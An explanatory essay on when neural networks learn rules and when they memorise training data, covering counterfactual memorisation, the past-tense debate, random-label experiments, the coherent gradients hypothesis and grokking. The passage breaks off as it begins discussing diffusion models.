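# When learning systems find the rule behind their data and when they memorise: the effect of consistent and inconsistent training signals

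## Rules, surface patterns and memorised answers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match those in a set of examples. The network can reach that match in different ways. It may have learned a rule, meaning a regularity that produced many of the training answers and also gives the right answer for new cases. It may rely on a surface pattern, a feature that agrees with the rule on familiar data but not elsewhere. Or it may have stored the answers one by one. In the 1950s, psychologists of language asked which of these children were doing, and in the 1980s they asked the same about networks. Important parts of the question are still open.

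A table might list 100 different sums, each adding two whole numbers between 0 and 49, with 95 right answers and five wrong ones, such as 12 + 7 = 21. Three different methods would reproduce this table exactly. The first stores all 100 answers and looks them up. The second stores only the five wrong answers and adds the two numbers in every other case. The third does the same as the second, but keeps only the last two digits of each total it calculates. This makes no difference within the table, because two whole numbers below 50 never add up to more than 98.

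Only new cases can distinguish the three procedures. The lookup table gives no answer for 23 + 31, which it does not contain, while addition and the shortcut both give 54. For 60 + 70, addition gives 130 and the shortcut gives 30. The shortcut matches addition on all 2,400 pairs of numbers below 50 that the table leaves out, so checking those pairs would not have exposed it.

The table doesn't show whether the five odd answers are typing errors or exceptions. An exception is an example whose correct answer departs from the rule, such as "went" as the past tense of "go".

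### Training, memorisation and capacity

Networks arrive at their solutions by gradient descent. For each training example, the training program computes a gradient, the direction and size of the weight change that would most quickly reduce the error on that example (mathematicians give it the opposite sign). It averages the gradients g₁, …, gₙ over a small batch of examples and takes a small step in the resulting direction:

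w ← w + η · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n

Here w denotes the weights and η the step size. The program then moves to another batch, usually passing through the whole dataset many times. When the batches are chosen randomly, the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

Training error is the share of training examples that the finished network gets wrong, and it is zero for all three ways of handling the sums. Generalisation means correctly answering cases that were not in the training data. Researchers normally estimate it on test data, which are examples from the same source that they held back from training. The sum 60 + 70 is a harder kind of new case because it is out of distribution, meaning that it comes from a different range than the training data.

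Memorisation is the slipperiest of these terms. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, notes that working definitions vary a good deal, and suggests that the quarrel over memorising and generalising is often a proxy for a vaguer one about whether networks understand anything. A useful definition asks a counterfactual question: would the model still be right about this example had the example been left out of training? Feldman put the idea forward in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, turned it into a measurement. For a training procedure A, a dataset S and its i-th example, with question xᵢ and answer yᵢ,

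mem(A, S, i) = Pr[a model trained on S answers yᵢ to xᵢ] − Pr[a model trained on S without example i answers yᵢ to xᵢ]

If the line 23 + 14 = 37 is removed from the table, a learner that adds still gives 37, so its memorisation score for that line is 0. If 12 + 7 = 21 is removed, the same learner gives 19 instead of 21, so the score is 1. A learner that only builds lookup tables scores 1 on every line. By this definition, the learner that adds has memorised five answers and the one that builds lookup tables has memorised a hundred, as it should be. But the shortcut also scores five. A low score is therefore evidence that a learner has not stored the answers, but it doesn't show whether the learner has found the rule or a surface pattern.

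Training is partly random, so a reliable score needs many runs with each example left out in turn, or millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks that had seen a given example with those that had not. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring examples were a mixture of atypical and mislabelled pictures. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied the definition to text, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still restates it in much the same form.

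Capacity is the amount of arbitrary information a model can store in its weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it by training language models on random strings. These strings contain no rule, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels on its own family of models and found about 0.78 bits per weight. The figure evidently depends on the task, the architecture and the training, so a value measured in one set-up can't be assumed to hold in another.

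### The past-tense debate

Researchers used new cases to test whether children had learned a rule before they tested networks this way. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Berko reasoned that a child who says "witches" may have memorised the word, but a child who gives "gutches" as the plural of the made-up word "gutch" must have some grasp of the rule. She showed picture cards to preschoolers and first-graders and asked them to complete sentences about invented things and actions. For the plural of "wug", 76% of the preschoolers and 97% of the first-graders said "wugs". For the past tense of "rick", 73% of each group said "ricked".

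The results for the rarer plural ending were very different. Although 99% of first-graders could say "glasses", only 39% could make "tasses" out of "tass", and 38% managed "gutches". Most of them therefore knew the familiar plural but could not extend its ending to a new word, which a test on real vocabulary would have missed.

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland built a network to find out whether such behaviour requires a rule in the head. One set of units represented sound features of a verb's root and another represented sound features of its past tense. Every unit in the first set had an adjustable connection to every unit in the second, initially set to zero. The training procedure slightly strengthened an output unit's connections from active input units when the output unit was wrongly off, and weakened them when it was wrongly on. The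 design did not include the instruction "add -ed". Rumelhart and McClelland compared the outcome they wanted to a honeycomb, whose regular shape arises from balls of wax pressing on one another, though nothing in the wax specifies that shape. They also wanted the network to reproduce the stage at which children who used to say "came" start saying "comed".

Pinker and Prince, who held that knowledge of language consists of mental rules, answered with a long critique in 1988. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, cites it for what has historically been the main criticism of networks, that they handle rule-like behaviour poorly. The worry was that the network had a shortcut that worked for familiar verbs but lacked the general rule, like a learner who gets familiar sums right without being able to add.

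McClelland and Patterson, replying later for the network side, spelled out how the two views' predictions differ. A symbolic rule applies equally to any verb stem, so its use should not depend on the verb's sound or meaning, and children should acquire it suddenly. A network should acquire the regular pattern gradually and apply it more readily to some verbs than to others. McClelland and Patterson concluded that the observations favour the network on each count, though McClelland was one of its builders. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear which side had won.

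Boleda thinks the two sides were describing different parts of the same thing. English has regular past tenses like "followed", irregular ones like "went", and some in between, like "sang" and "drank". Recent studies of the internals of large language models find small components that handle a single grammatical construction in a nearly rule-like way, alongside processing spread over the whole network. If that is right, the claim that networks cannot have rules is too strong. Whether a particular network has a particular rule still has to be checked case by case.

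### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016, usually dated to its 2017 publication), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in standard image collections with a random one, then trained ordinary image classifiers on the result without changing any settings. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, so guessing is right about 10% of the time. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures in a thousand classes. The figures below come from runs without regularisation, which is any added penalty or procedure that favours small weights or simple solutions.

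| Dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks memorised almost all of a million arbitrary labels, and they also fitted images made of noise. In a variant closer to the table of sums, the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels. The networks again fitted all the labels, but test error rose steadily with the share that were corrupted, so the networks were learning the regularity that remained and memorising the rest.

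This counts against capacity as the explanation of generalisation. In classical statistics, if a learner can choose only from a limited set of functions, then with enough data its training error will be close to its error on new cases. Networks have far too many weights for this to apply directly. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any answers to n questions described by d numbers each, so 202 weights would be enough for the 100 sums. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the obvious way to defend the capacity explanation. Perhaps a network could in principle express almost any function, but gradient descent only ever reaches a small, well-behaved subset.

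Random labels rule out that explanation, because a learner confined to a small subset of functions could not have fitted them without training error. Only the labels differ between the rows of the table. The network, its size and the training method stay the same, so capacity cannot explain the difference in generalisation.

The result is consistent with the classical theorems, which give conditions that guarantee good generalisation. Networks can evidently generalise well without that guarantee. Regularisation still helps: on ImageNet, the full set of regularisers raised test accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%. But on CIFAR10 the gain was only about three points, and when a network does well with every regulariser off, most of its success must come from something else.

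### Three senses of signal coherence

The runs differed in how their training examples related to one another. Signal coherence is the degree to which examples push a model towards one common solution, but the term has three meanings that are easy to confuse.

The narrowest sense of consistency concerns gradients, which is where *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) looks for an answer to the random-label puzzle. If the weight change that improves a network's answer to 23 + 14 also improves its answer to 31 + 8, the two examples reinforce each other when the training program averages their weight changes. Researchers can measure this agreement, which depends on the particular network and the moment in training.

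Data are predictable if the answer can be worked out from the question. Data can be free of contradictions and still not be predictable. Zhang and colleagues kept each random label fixed throughout training, so no picture ever appeared with two different labels, but the other 49,999 pictures gave no help in predicting the label of any one.

Another factor is variety, meaning many different examples that share one cause. Berko noticed that first-graders know "beautiful" and "thankful", but judged these too few for a young child to start attaching -ful to new nouns. A table that repeats 2 + 3 = 5 a hundred times has perfectly predictable answers and gradients that agree perfectly, but it contains almost no evidence that the rule is addition. A hundred different sums provide that evidence, even if five of them are wrong and their gradients conflict with the rest.

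### Why the data do not settle the solution

Even when a finite set of examples is consistent, infinitely many functions fit it and disagree on other inputs. Which one a system learns must therefore depend on something other than fit, usually called inductive bias.

Zhang and colleagues worked out the case of linear models, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a model predicts the answer to a + b as w₁a + w₂b and is trained on the single sum 3 + 3 = 6. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit perfectly. The weights (1, 1) add the two numbers, while (2, 0) doubles the first and ignores the second. Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) can only move along the direction of the example's inputs, (3, 3), so it stops at (1, 1) and learns addition. Of all the weights that fit, these also have the smallest w₁² + w₂².

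Training the model on 2 + 4 = 6 instead, with the same procedure, gives weights of (0.6, 1.2), again the smallest that fit, and the model answers 9 to 5 + 5. The preference for small weights was the same in both runs but happened to produce the correct rule only in the earlier one. Adding a second, different sum such as 5 + 1 = 6 leaves (1, 1) as the only solution, so varied examples can determine the rule when the preference for small weights does not. Two sums are enough here only because the model has just two weights; in a network with thousands, many other solutions would still fit.

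Many theorists have proposed that networks generalise because gradient descent prefers simple solutions among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such a preference may exist but argue that it does not yet explain anything, because what counts as simple depends on how the functions are written down, and they know of no theorem connecting an individual function's simplicity to its success on new cases. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found a counterexample to the crudest version of the proposal, that solutions with smaller weights generalise better. In a handwritten digit recognition task, preprocessing the images raised the size of the smallest-weight solution from about 220 to 390 but halved its test error. A preference for simplicity seems to help when the source of the data is simple in the same sense, which is an assumption about the data.

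Even a perfect test score does not show how a model will behave on inputs unlike its training data. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small language model on strings consisting of some number of a's followed by equally many b's. These strings follow two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the model openings such as "abaa", which break the second rule and so never occur in training. The model still made the counts match in 43.7% of cases. Two further models, which had received additional helpful or misleading training on such openings, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently from the first model and from each other. The extra training caused these differences, so the comparison does not measure how far inductive bias alone can vary. It does show that the ordinary test could not detect the differences, just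 as sums below 50 cannot reveal the missing hundreds.

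## How agreeing examples reinforce one another

Gradient descent tends to find solutions that also work on new cases, and this may be because it averages the gradients of individual training examples. Chatterjee (2020) pointed out in *Coherent Gradients* that the examples interact only in this averaging step, so if training favours what they have in common, it must do so there.

Chatterjee compared networks with decision trees, an older kind of learner that sorts examples into groups using a series of questions about them. When the examples have a lot in common, a few questions are enough. When the labels are random, the tree keeps splitting until every example has its own group, at which point it has memorised the data. This behaviour is well understood in trees, and Chatterjee proposed that something similar happens in networks, an idea called the coherent gradients hypothesis. Similar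 examples have similar gradients, so when the gradients are averaged, the directions that many examples share add up and outweigh those specific to a single example. Weights change in proportion to the average gradient, so they mostly change in ways that help many examples at once.

The simplest case has two examples, a and b. Suppose the network could improve its answer to each in two equally good ways, one of which is the same for both. The gradient of a is then pₐ + c and the gradient of b is p_b + c, where c is shared and pₐ and p_b are specific to each example. Their sum is pₐ + p_b + 2c, so the shared improvement is reinforced twice as strongly as either of the others. Which examples count as similar in this way depends on the current weights. At the start of training, they are mostly ones that are superficially alike, such as two images that differ in a few pixels, but similarity comes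 to reflect the task as training goes on.

### Ninety regular examples and ten exceptions

Suppose a batch has 100 examples, each with a gradient of length 1. Ninety follow a rule, and each of their gradients has a component of 0.5 along one common direction. The rest of each gradient, about 0.87 long, is shared with no other example. The other ten examples are exceptions, and their gradients are at right angles to each other and to all the rest. The 100 gradients add up to a push of 90 × 0.5 = 45 in the common direction and a push of 1 in each exception's direction. The program then divides the total by 100, which keeps the ratio at 45 to 1.

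The effect on each example depends on the dot product, which multiplies two gradients component by component and adds the results. The product is positive when the gradients agree, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they conflict. For a small step, the loss on an example (the measure of error that training reduces) falls in proportion to the dot product of its own gradient with the summed gradient. For a regular example, this dot product is 0.5 × 45 plus 0.75 from its private part, or 23.25. For an exception, it is 1. The loss on a regular example therefore falls about 23 times as fast, although all the gradients have the same length.

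An example of the rule that was not in the batch would get 0.5 × 45 = 22.5, nearly the full benefit, while a new exception would get nothing. Removing one regular example from the batch lowers the common push from 45 to 44.5, whereas removing an exception eliminates the push in its direction. Learning theorists call a training procedure stable if its result depends little on any single example, and they have proved that stable procedures generalise. This notion of stability is close to the counterfactual definition of memorisation.

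These numbers apply when the exceptions neither help nor hinder the rule. A real exception can hinder it, as "went" hinders "-ed", and its dot product with the common direction would then be negative.

### Measuring the agreement

Chatterjee and Zielinski, in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, turned the idea into a measure of coherence:

α = E[g · g′] / E[g · g]

Here g and g′ are the gradients of two examples drawn at random, possibly the same one twice, and E denotes the average over all draws. The numerator is proportional to the loss reduction from one shared step, and the denominator is proportional to the reduction possible if each example had its own step. If all the gradients are identical, a shared step reduces the loss as much as separate steps would, so α is 1. If there are m gradients, all orthogonal (at right angles) to one another, the dot product is zero unless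 both draws pick the same example, which happens one time in m, so α is 1/m. If the average gradient is zero, α is zero.

Multiplying α by m gives the average number of examples that each one helps, counting itself. In the batch of 100, the summed gradient has a squared length of 45² + 90 × 0.75 + 10 = 2,102.5. Dividing by 100² gives α ≈ 0.21, so each example helps about 21 on average. This average combines regular examples, which help 23 each, with exceptions, which help only themselves.

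Chatterjee and Zielinski trained one ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet and another on the same labels with every picture replaced by random noise. Both networks fitted their training data. The researchers measured coherence on samples of 50,000 examples. While the loss was falling, each real picture helped about 20 examples, with a peak of about 40. Each noise picture usually helped fewer than five. Even for real pictures, α was only about 20/50,000, or 0.0004. Two photographs chosen at random hardly agree, and their agreement matters because there are so many photographs. Such small values are also a problem for the theory. Chatterjee and Zielinski proved a limit on the gap between training and test loss that tightens as coherence rises, but they describe it as extremely loose, and coherence affects it strongly only when α is close to 1.

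In AlexNet, an older image classifier, each noise picture unexpectedly helped about 40 examples at the peak, as many as each real picture had in ResNet-50, although real pictures in AlexNet still helped more than twice as many. When Chatterjee and Zielinski measured each layer separately, they found that each noise picture helped only itself in the first layer, while noise and real data had comparable coherence in the later layers. They concluded that much of the memorising happened in the first layer and that averaging over the whole network had hidden this. Because they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result, it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been, though a two-layer toy model shows the same effect.

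A high α also doesn't show what the examples agree about. For instance, sums of numbers below 50 support addition and the two-digit shortcut equally. The agreement might even come from the form of the answers. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes a way to check this in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It rewrites the same benchmark questions for different answer formats, then compares gradient directions within and between the resulting 35 datasets.

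### Noisy labels, easy pictures and hard ones

Chatterjee shuffled labels to make training examples less similar to one another. He could not simply list which examples a network treats as similar, because the list changes with the weights. He shuffled the labels of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits and trained the same small network on each version, with no regularisation, for about 170 passes through the data.

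The network eventually fitted all five versions perfectly, but it learned the noisier ones more slowly. When only some of the labels were shuffled, it learned the correctly labelled images about as fast as those in the clean dataset, and the mislabelled ones about as slowly as those in the fully shuffled dataset. It learned the correctly labelled images more slowly when there were fewer of them. The hypothesis predicts these results, but other hypotheses might too. Chatterjee also examined the gradients directly, using a sample of 400 examples and 600 weights. Over the first ten steps, the average correctly labelled image contributed more to the fall in loss than the average mislabelled one, a difference he called "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

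The ImageNet experiments are more informative because nobody had altered the labels. Chatterjee and Zielinski built two datasets from the ImageNet training pictures, each with 500,000 pictures for training and 50,000 for testing. One contained pictures that a ResNet-50 reliably learns early, and the other contained pictures it reliably learns late. Training on the early-learned pictures produced clearly higher coherence and a smaller gap between training and test performance than training on the late-learned ones.

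Easy pictures seem to be easy because of their relation to the rest of the data, rather than because of some property of their own, such as larger gradients. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a network on one picture at a time and counted the steps it needed to learn each one. Easy and hard pictures did not differ significantly. The network learned the easy ones faster only when it trained on many of them together.

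They also tested the idea that gradient descent fits simple functions first. If so, hard pictures, meaning those learned late in training, should lie close to the boundary between classes, and a network trained on them should place the boundary well enough to classify the easy ones. That network got only 17% of the easy test pictures right, against 71% for a network trained on other easy pictures. The hard pictures evidently do not define the classes by themselves. Wrong labels may explain some of the poor score, since they are likely to be more common among pictures learned late.

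### Suppressing the private directions

If private directions cause memorisation, removing them from the weight change should prevent it. Chatterjee tested this with winsorising. For each weight, the modified program takes the 100 values contributed by the examples in a batch and clips the c highest and c lowest to the nearest remaining value. In the batch of 90 and 10, if each direction were a single weight, 99 of the 100 values for an exception's weight would be zero. Clipping one value at each end would remove the exception's push and leave the common push of 45 unchanged.

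On MNIST with shuffled labels, clipping more than one value at each end kept training accuracy from rising above the share of correct labels, which means the network had largely stopped memorising the wrong ones. Under heavy clipping, however, training and test accuracy both peaked and then declined.

Winsorising needs a separate gradient for every example, which takes too much computation on ImageNet. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore computed the average gradient of each of three groups of 256 pictures and, for each weight, took the median of the three values, which requires less computation. A gradient component that comes from only one picture affects only one of the averages, so the median tends to discard it. The control run was identical except that it took the average of the three values.

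| Training pictures | Gap with the average | Gap with the median | What the median run learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet | 47.15 points | 43.34 points | nearly all of the training set |
| Half replaced by noise | 77.13 points | 25.90 points | the real pictures but not the noise |
| All replaced by noise | memorised the noise | no gap | nothing |

The gap is the difference between training and test accuracy. This experiment is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because it changes the proposed mechanism directly and the memorisation of noise disappears. The effect on real photographs, shown in the first row, is weaker. The gap shrank by less than four points, so either private directions account for little of the ordinary gap or a median of three fails to remove many of them. The method also suppresses rare exceptions whether they are right or wrong. For example, a network trained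 this way on English verbs would tend not to learn rare irregular past tenses or typing errors.

In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), training with steps about as large as they can be without becoming unstable gives some groups of examples an advantage. The paper tests whether gradient size alone, rather than agreement between gradients, explains this advantage. The advantage disappeared when outlying examples lay just as far from the rest of the data but in random directions instead of a shared one, whereas it would have remained if only size mattered.

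### Shared signals in deep linear networks

Deep linear networks give a mathematical version of the same result. Their layers have no nonlinear step in between, so they can only compute weighted sums, but training is still nonlinear because the layers multiply one another. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) derived formulas for how these networks' training and test errors change during training. The networks learn separate patterns linking inputs to outputs, called modes, and learn strong modes faster than weak ones. A signal that many examples share is concentrated in a strong mode. As one of the researchers explains in the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, random labels spread the same total signal over many modes, and the network learns each of them more slowly.

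A toy problem from Chatterjee and Zielinski shows what depth adds. Each of four training examples has an answer of +1 or −1, a private input, and an input shared by all four. Both inputs equal the answer. In a single-layer model, all four examples increase the shared weight but only one increases each private weight, so the shared weight grows four times as fast. Training stops when the shared weight is 0.8 and each private weight is 0.2, since a shared and a private weight then add up to 1. For a fifth example, whose private input was not used in training, the model's answer has a magnitude of 0.8 instead of the correct 1.

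The two-layer version replaces each weight with a product u · w, with both factors starting at 0.01. The push on u is proportional to w and the push on w is proportional to u, so their growth compounds. The shared factors get four times the push, so by the time they have grown a hundredfold, to about 1, the private ones have grown only by the fourth root of a hundred, or about 3.2. The shared product ends up at roughly 0.999 and each private one at roughly 0.001, a thousandfold difference, and the model gets the fifth example almost exactly right.

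In a related toy network, one hidden neuron received the shared input and another, the memorising neuron, received only private inputs. The first neuron overtook the memorising one even when the memorising one began with a weight 10 or 20 times as large. With a large enough head start, though, the memorising neuron stayed ahead and the network generalised badly. The essay draws on *The Neural Race Reduction*, by Saxe and Sodhani, to argue more broadly that when a network could solve a problem in several ways, the way it learns fastest tends to dominate.

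### After the regular examples are fitted

All of these arguments apply only while the examples still have nonzero gradients. Once a network answers an example correctly and confidently, its gradient on that example shrinks towards zero. In the batch of 100, by the time the regular gradients have shrunk to about 7% of their original length, the ten exceptions account for half of the fall in loss. When the regular gradients reach zero, α drops from 0.21 to 0.01, and each exception's gradient reduces only its own loss.

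Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, objected that this intuition "only holds at the very beginning of training". He trained a small network on 15,000 artificial data points that formed 30 clusters in two classes, and called a point difficult if it resembled the opposite class more than its own. In the first few steps the loss on the difficult points rose, a sign that their gradients conflicted with those of the regular points. By about the sixth step, the difficult points contributed as much to the total loss as all the regular points together. From then on, training lowered some neurons' responses to whole clusters of regular points, although the gradients from those points pushed the responses up. The finished network still classified 96.1% of the test data correctly.

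Chatterjee had seen much the same pattern on MNIST. With 25% or 50% of the labels shuffled, the correctly labelled images contributed most to the fall in loss at first, and the mislabelled ones took over once the network had fitted the others. With 75% shuffled, there were so many mislabelled images that they contributed most throughout. The two sides roughly agree on what happens. Chatterjee uses the late phase to explain why overfitting grows with longer training and why stopping early helps. Carbonnelle wants an explanation of the finished network to cover what the hard examples do during the rest of training.

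The hypothesis explains the order in which a network learns things better than it explains the final weights. To explain the weights, it also needs the claim that late changes specific to individual examples leave the shared solution mostly intact. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that the gradients of mislabelled examples are too weak to interfere with those of correct ones. They also concede that mislabelled examples can agree with one another to some extent, and that test performance worsens as a network learns them.

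"The very beginning" does seem too narrow for ImageNet, where coherence stayed at around 20 while the loss was falling. But Chatterjee and Zielinski had already called the connection between gradient alignment and generalisation "complicated" in a 2020 paper that Carbonnelle quotes, and their 2022 measurements make coherence harder to interpret. They found that it usually rises from a low value to a peak and then falls, on real and random data alike. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because if only a fraction p of the examples still have gradients, α is p times what it would be for those examples alone. Falling coherence late in training therefore does not by itself show that a network has switched from learning a rule to memorising. In the first few steps, coherence can be high even for pure noise, because all the examples push the network away from poor starting weights.

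The theory also predicts that, with small enough steps, further training never narrows the gap between training and test performance. Chatterjee and Zielinski wrote that a violation in practice would reveal a limitation of the theory. Grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new cases jumps long after it has fitted its training data, looks like such a violation.

### Agreement in models of fluid flow

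Chatterjee and Zielinski studied only images and left other kinds of data as an open question. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues, 2026) examined models that simulate fluids. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict the next state of a sequence and then use that prediction as the next input, as language models do.

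The data were simulated fluid flows, which exactly follow the same known equations at every moment and from every starting condition. If a network had learned those equations, correcting its error at one time step should also help at the others. The researchers trained two common types of network, three times each, on 6,500 simulated flows from each of three families of starting conditions. They then measured how much a weight change based on one test example would affect the prediction for another.

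The effect was strong within the same time step, faded quickly as the steps moved apart, and was almost absent between families. This held for both types of network and for a second set of fluids governed by different equations. The time pattern was present throughout training. Amarel and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned separate local approximations instead of one law, even though their one-step predictions were good. If they are right, training examples can all follow a single rule and still produce gradients that disagree. Whether the gradients agree also depends on how the network represents its inputs, and these networks represented different flows as if they were different tasks.

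These numbers cannot be compared with those from ImageNet because the measure was a weighted overlap between gradients, not α. Chatterjee and Zielinski's theory also does not support inferring poor generalisation from poor overlap. In their theory, coherence leads to generalisation, but they note that a network can generalise with little coherence if it has enough training examples.

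## How the balance shifts during training

In small networks that learn arithmetic, more training can narrow the gap between training and test performance, although Chatterjee and Zielinski's theory says it never should, at least when the training steps are small. In image generators, the gap stays closed for a long time and then opens. In large language models, it can both widen and narrow within a single training run. Whether a network first finds the rule or memorises the examples depends on how quickly it can do each, and the solution it ends with depends on which one further training favours.

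### Grokking

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2021, in small networks trained on arithmetic tables. The usual task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 60 + 70 gives 17. Researchers train a small transformer on some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and test it on the rest. Within a few passes through the training data, it answers every training question correctly, but its test accuracy stays poor until much later, when it climbs to nearly 100%.

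Nanda and colleagues later examined the weights of such networks and found a procedure for modular addition that uses trigonometric functions. The procedure grew smoothly and kept strengthening long after training accuracy had reached 100%, so the networks were changing gradually inside even though their test accuracy jumped suddenly.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an answer based on weight decay, a form of regularisation that constantly pulls weights towards zero. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the prediction loss keeps falling as the right answer's logit rises above the others, even when all the answers are already right. Larger weights produce larger logits. Weight decay pushes the other way by adding a penalty:

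total loss = prediction loss + α · ½‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms that turn questions into logits. One has stored the training answers and the other adds. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller norm. If the adding circuit is more efficient, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the stored answers. Training accuracy stays at 100% throughout, and test accuracy rises once the adding circuit mostly determines the network's answers to new questions.

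On this account, grokking requires a generalising circuit that is more efficient than memorising and takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues used an artificial model made of two lookup tables to check that these conditions are enough. One table was right on every question, while the other was right on the training questions but confidently wrong on the test questions. Training adjusted only how strongly each table counted. Each strength was a product of two numbers, so a small starting value slowed its growth, much as in Chatterjee and Zielinski's two-layer toy problem.

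When the correct table was more efficient but slower to learn, it began to grow noticeably by about step 2,500 and then replaced the other table, and test loss fell late. When it was less efficient, it never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss, so there was no grokking. The researchers set the efficiency and learning speed of each table by hand, so the model shows what would follow from the three conditions, but not whether real networks meet them.

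### The critical dataset size

The argument that the adding circuit needs less norm is based on what happens when the dataset gains one example. The network needs extra norm to fit the new example only if it doesn't already answer it correctly. A circuit that adds always does, but a circuit that stores answers almost never does. The norm needed to memorise should therefore grow with the dataset, while the norm needed for the rule stays the same.

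Suppose, using invented numbers, that each stored answer needs its own weights, whose squares add up to 1, and that an equally confident adding circuit needs weights whose squares add up to 1,600, however many examples there are. With 400 training examples, the stored answers have a total sum of squares of 400, so weight decay favours storing. With 6,400 examples, their total is 6,400, so weight decay favours adding. The two totals are equal at the critical dataset size, which here is 1,600 examples. A network should grok if its dataset is well above that size and keep relying on memorisation if it is well below.

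Varma and colleagues measured the parameter norm each kind of circuit needs to reach a given logit, using networks with only one kind of circuit. They obtained pure memorisers by training on random labels. For pure adders, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which the trigonometric procedure supplied more than 95% of the size of the logits. The memorisers needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the adders needed about the same norm at every size. The norm needed varied a good deal with the random starting weights, and at the extremes some memorisers were more efficient than some adders, so the critical dataset size is a range that shifts from run to run.

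### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the critical size exists, a network should be able to lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they generalised perfectly, then continued training them on a subset of the same questions, with no new or contradictory examples. The theory predicts that below the critical size, storing the answers becomes more efficient than using the rule, so the network should drift back to stored answers, a change the researchers called ungrokking.

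Test accuracy stayed high for large subsets and fell to almost zero for small ones, with a sharp transition in between. The theory also predicts that stronger weight decay should speed up the change without altering the subset size at which it happens, because the critical size depends only on the relative efficiency of the two circuits. As predicted, the curves for different strengths of weight decay overlapped almost perfectly. This is the most persuasive test in the paper, because ordinary forgetting, in which new material displaces old, would not obviously produce either result, and the experiment worked on several other tasks too.

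The evidence for semi-grokking is thinner. Near the critical size, where the circuits are about equally efficient, the theory does not predict whether a network will settle on a mixture, with middling test accuracy, or on one circuit alone. Varma and colleagues ran 200 training runs, ten for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, and found at least six clear cases of semi-grokking, including one where test accuracy settled at 83%. Many other runs hovered at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully, and the researchers guess that many of the six would also have generalised fully with longer training.

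Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, also varied the network's hidden size, the number of values it uses to represent each input. A network with a hidden size of 64 reached nearly perfect accuracy on new sums from 3,000 examples, while one with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000. Larger networks could memorise more random labels, yet they needed less data to grok, which counts against the idea that spare capacity simply encourages memorising.

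One of the smallest networks, with a hidden size of 8, could not store all 3,000 examples. It memorised some of them, then began to generalise before its training accuracy reached 100%, because learning the rule was the only way left to reduce the error. The norm of the weights usually rises in such runs, whereas it tends to fall in grokking. With little data, making the networks larger first improved accuracy on new sums, then worsened it as they became able to store every example, and then improved it again as the critical dataset size fell below the actual size.

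Weight decay explains how grokking can break Chatterjee and Zielinski's prediction. Their argument is about the gradients that come from examples, but weight decay acts independently of the examples and continues after their gradients have faded. Power and colleagues also saw grokking without weight decay, though it is slower and often harder to produce. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their account and speculate that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay. They also don't explain why the adding circuit takes longer to learn, or why the delay grows so much as the dataset shrinks.

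### The rule first: image and text generators

Diffusion models, which underlie many image generators, learn in the opposite order. Training adds random noise to examples and adjusts the network to remove it. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. If the network minimised its training loss perfectly, every picture it produced would be a copy of one in the training data. A generator that memorises therefore copies its training pictures, while one that generalises produces new pictures that could have come from the same source.

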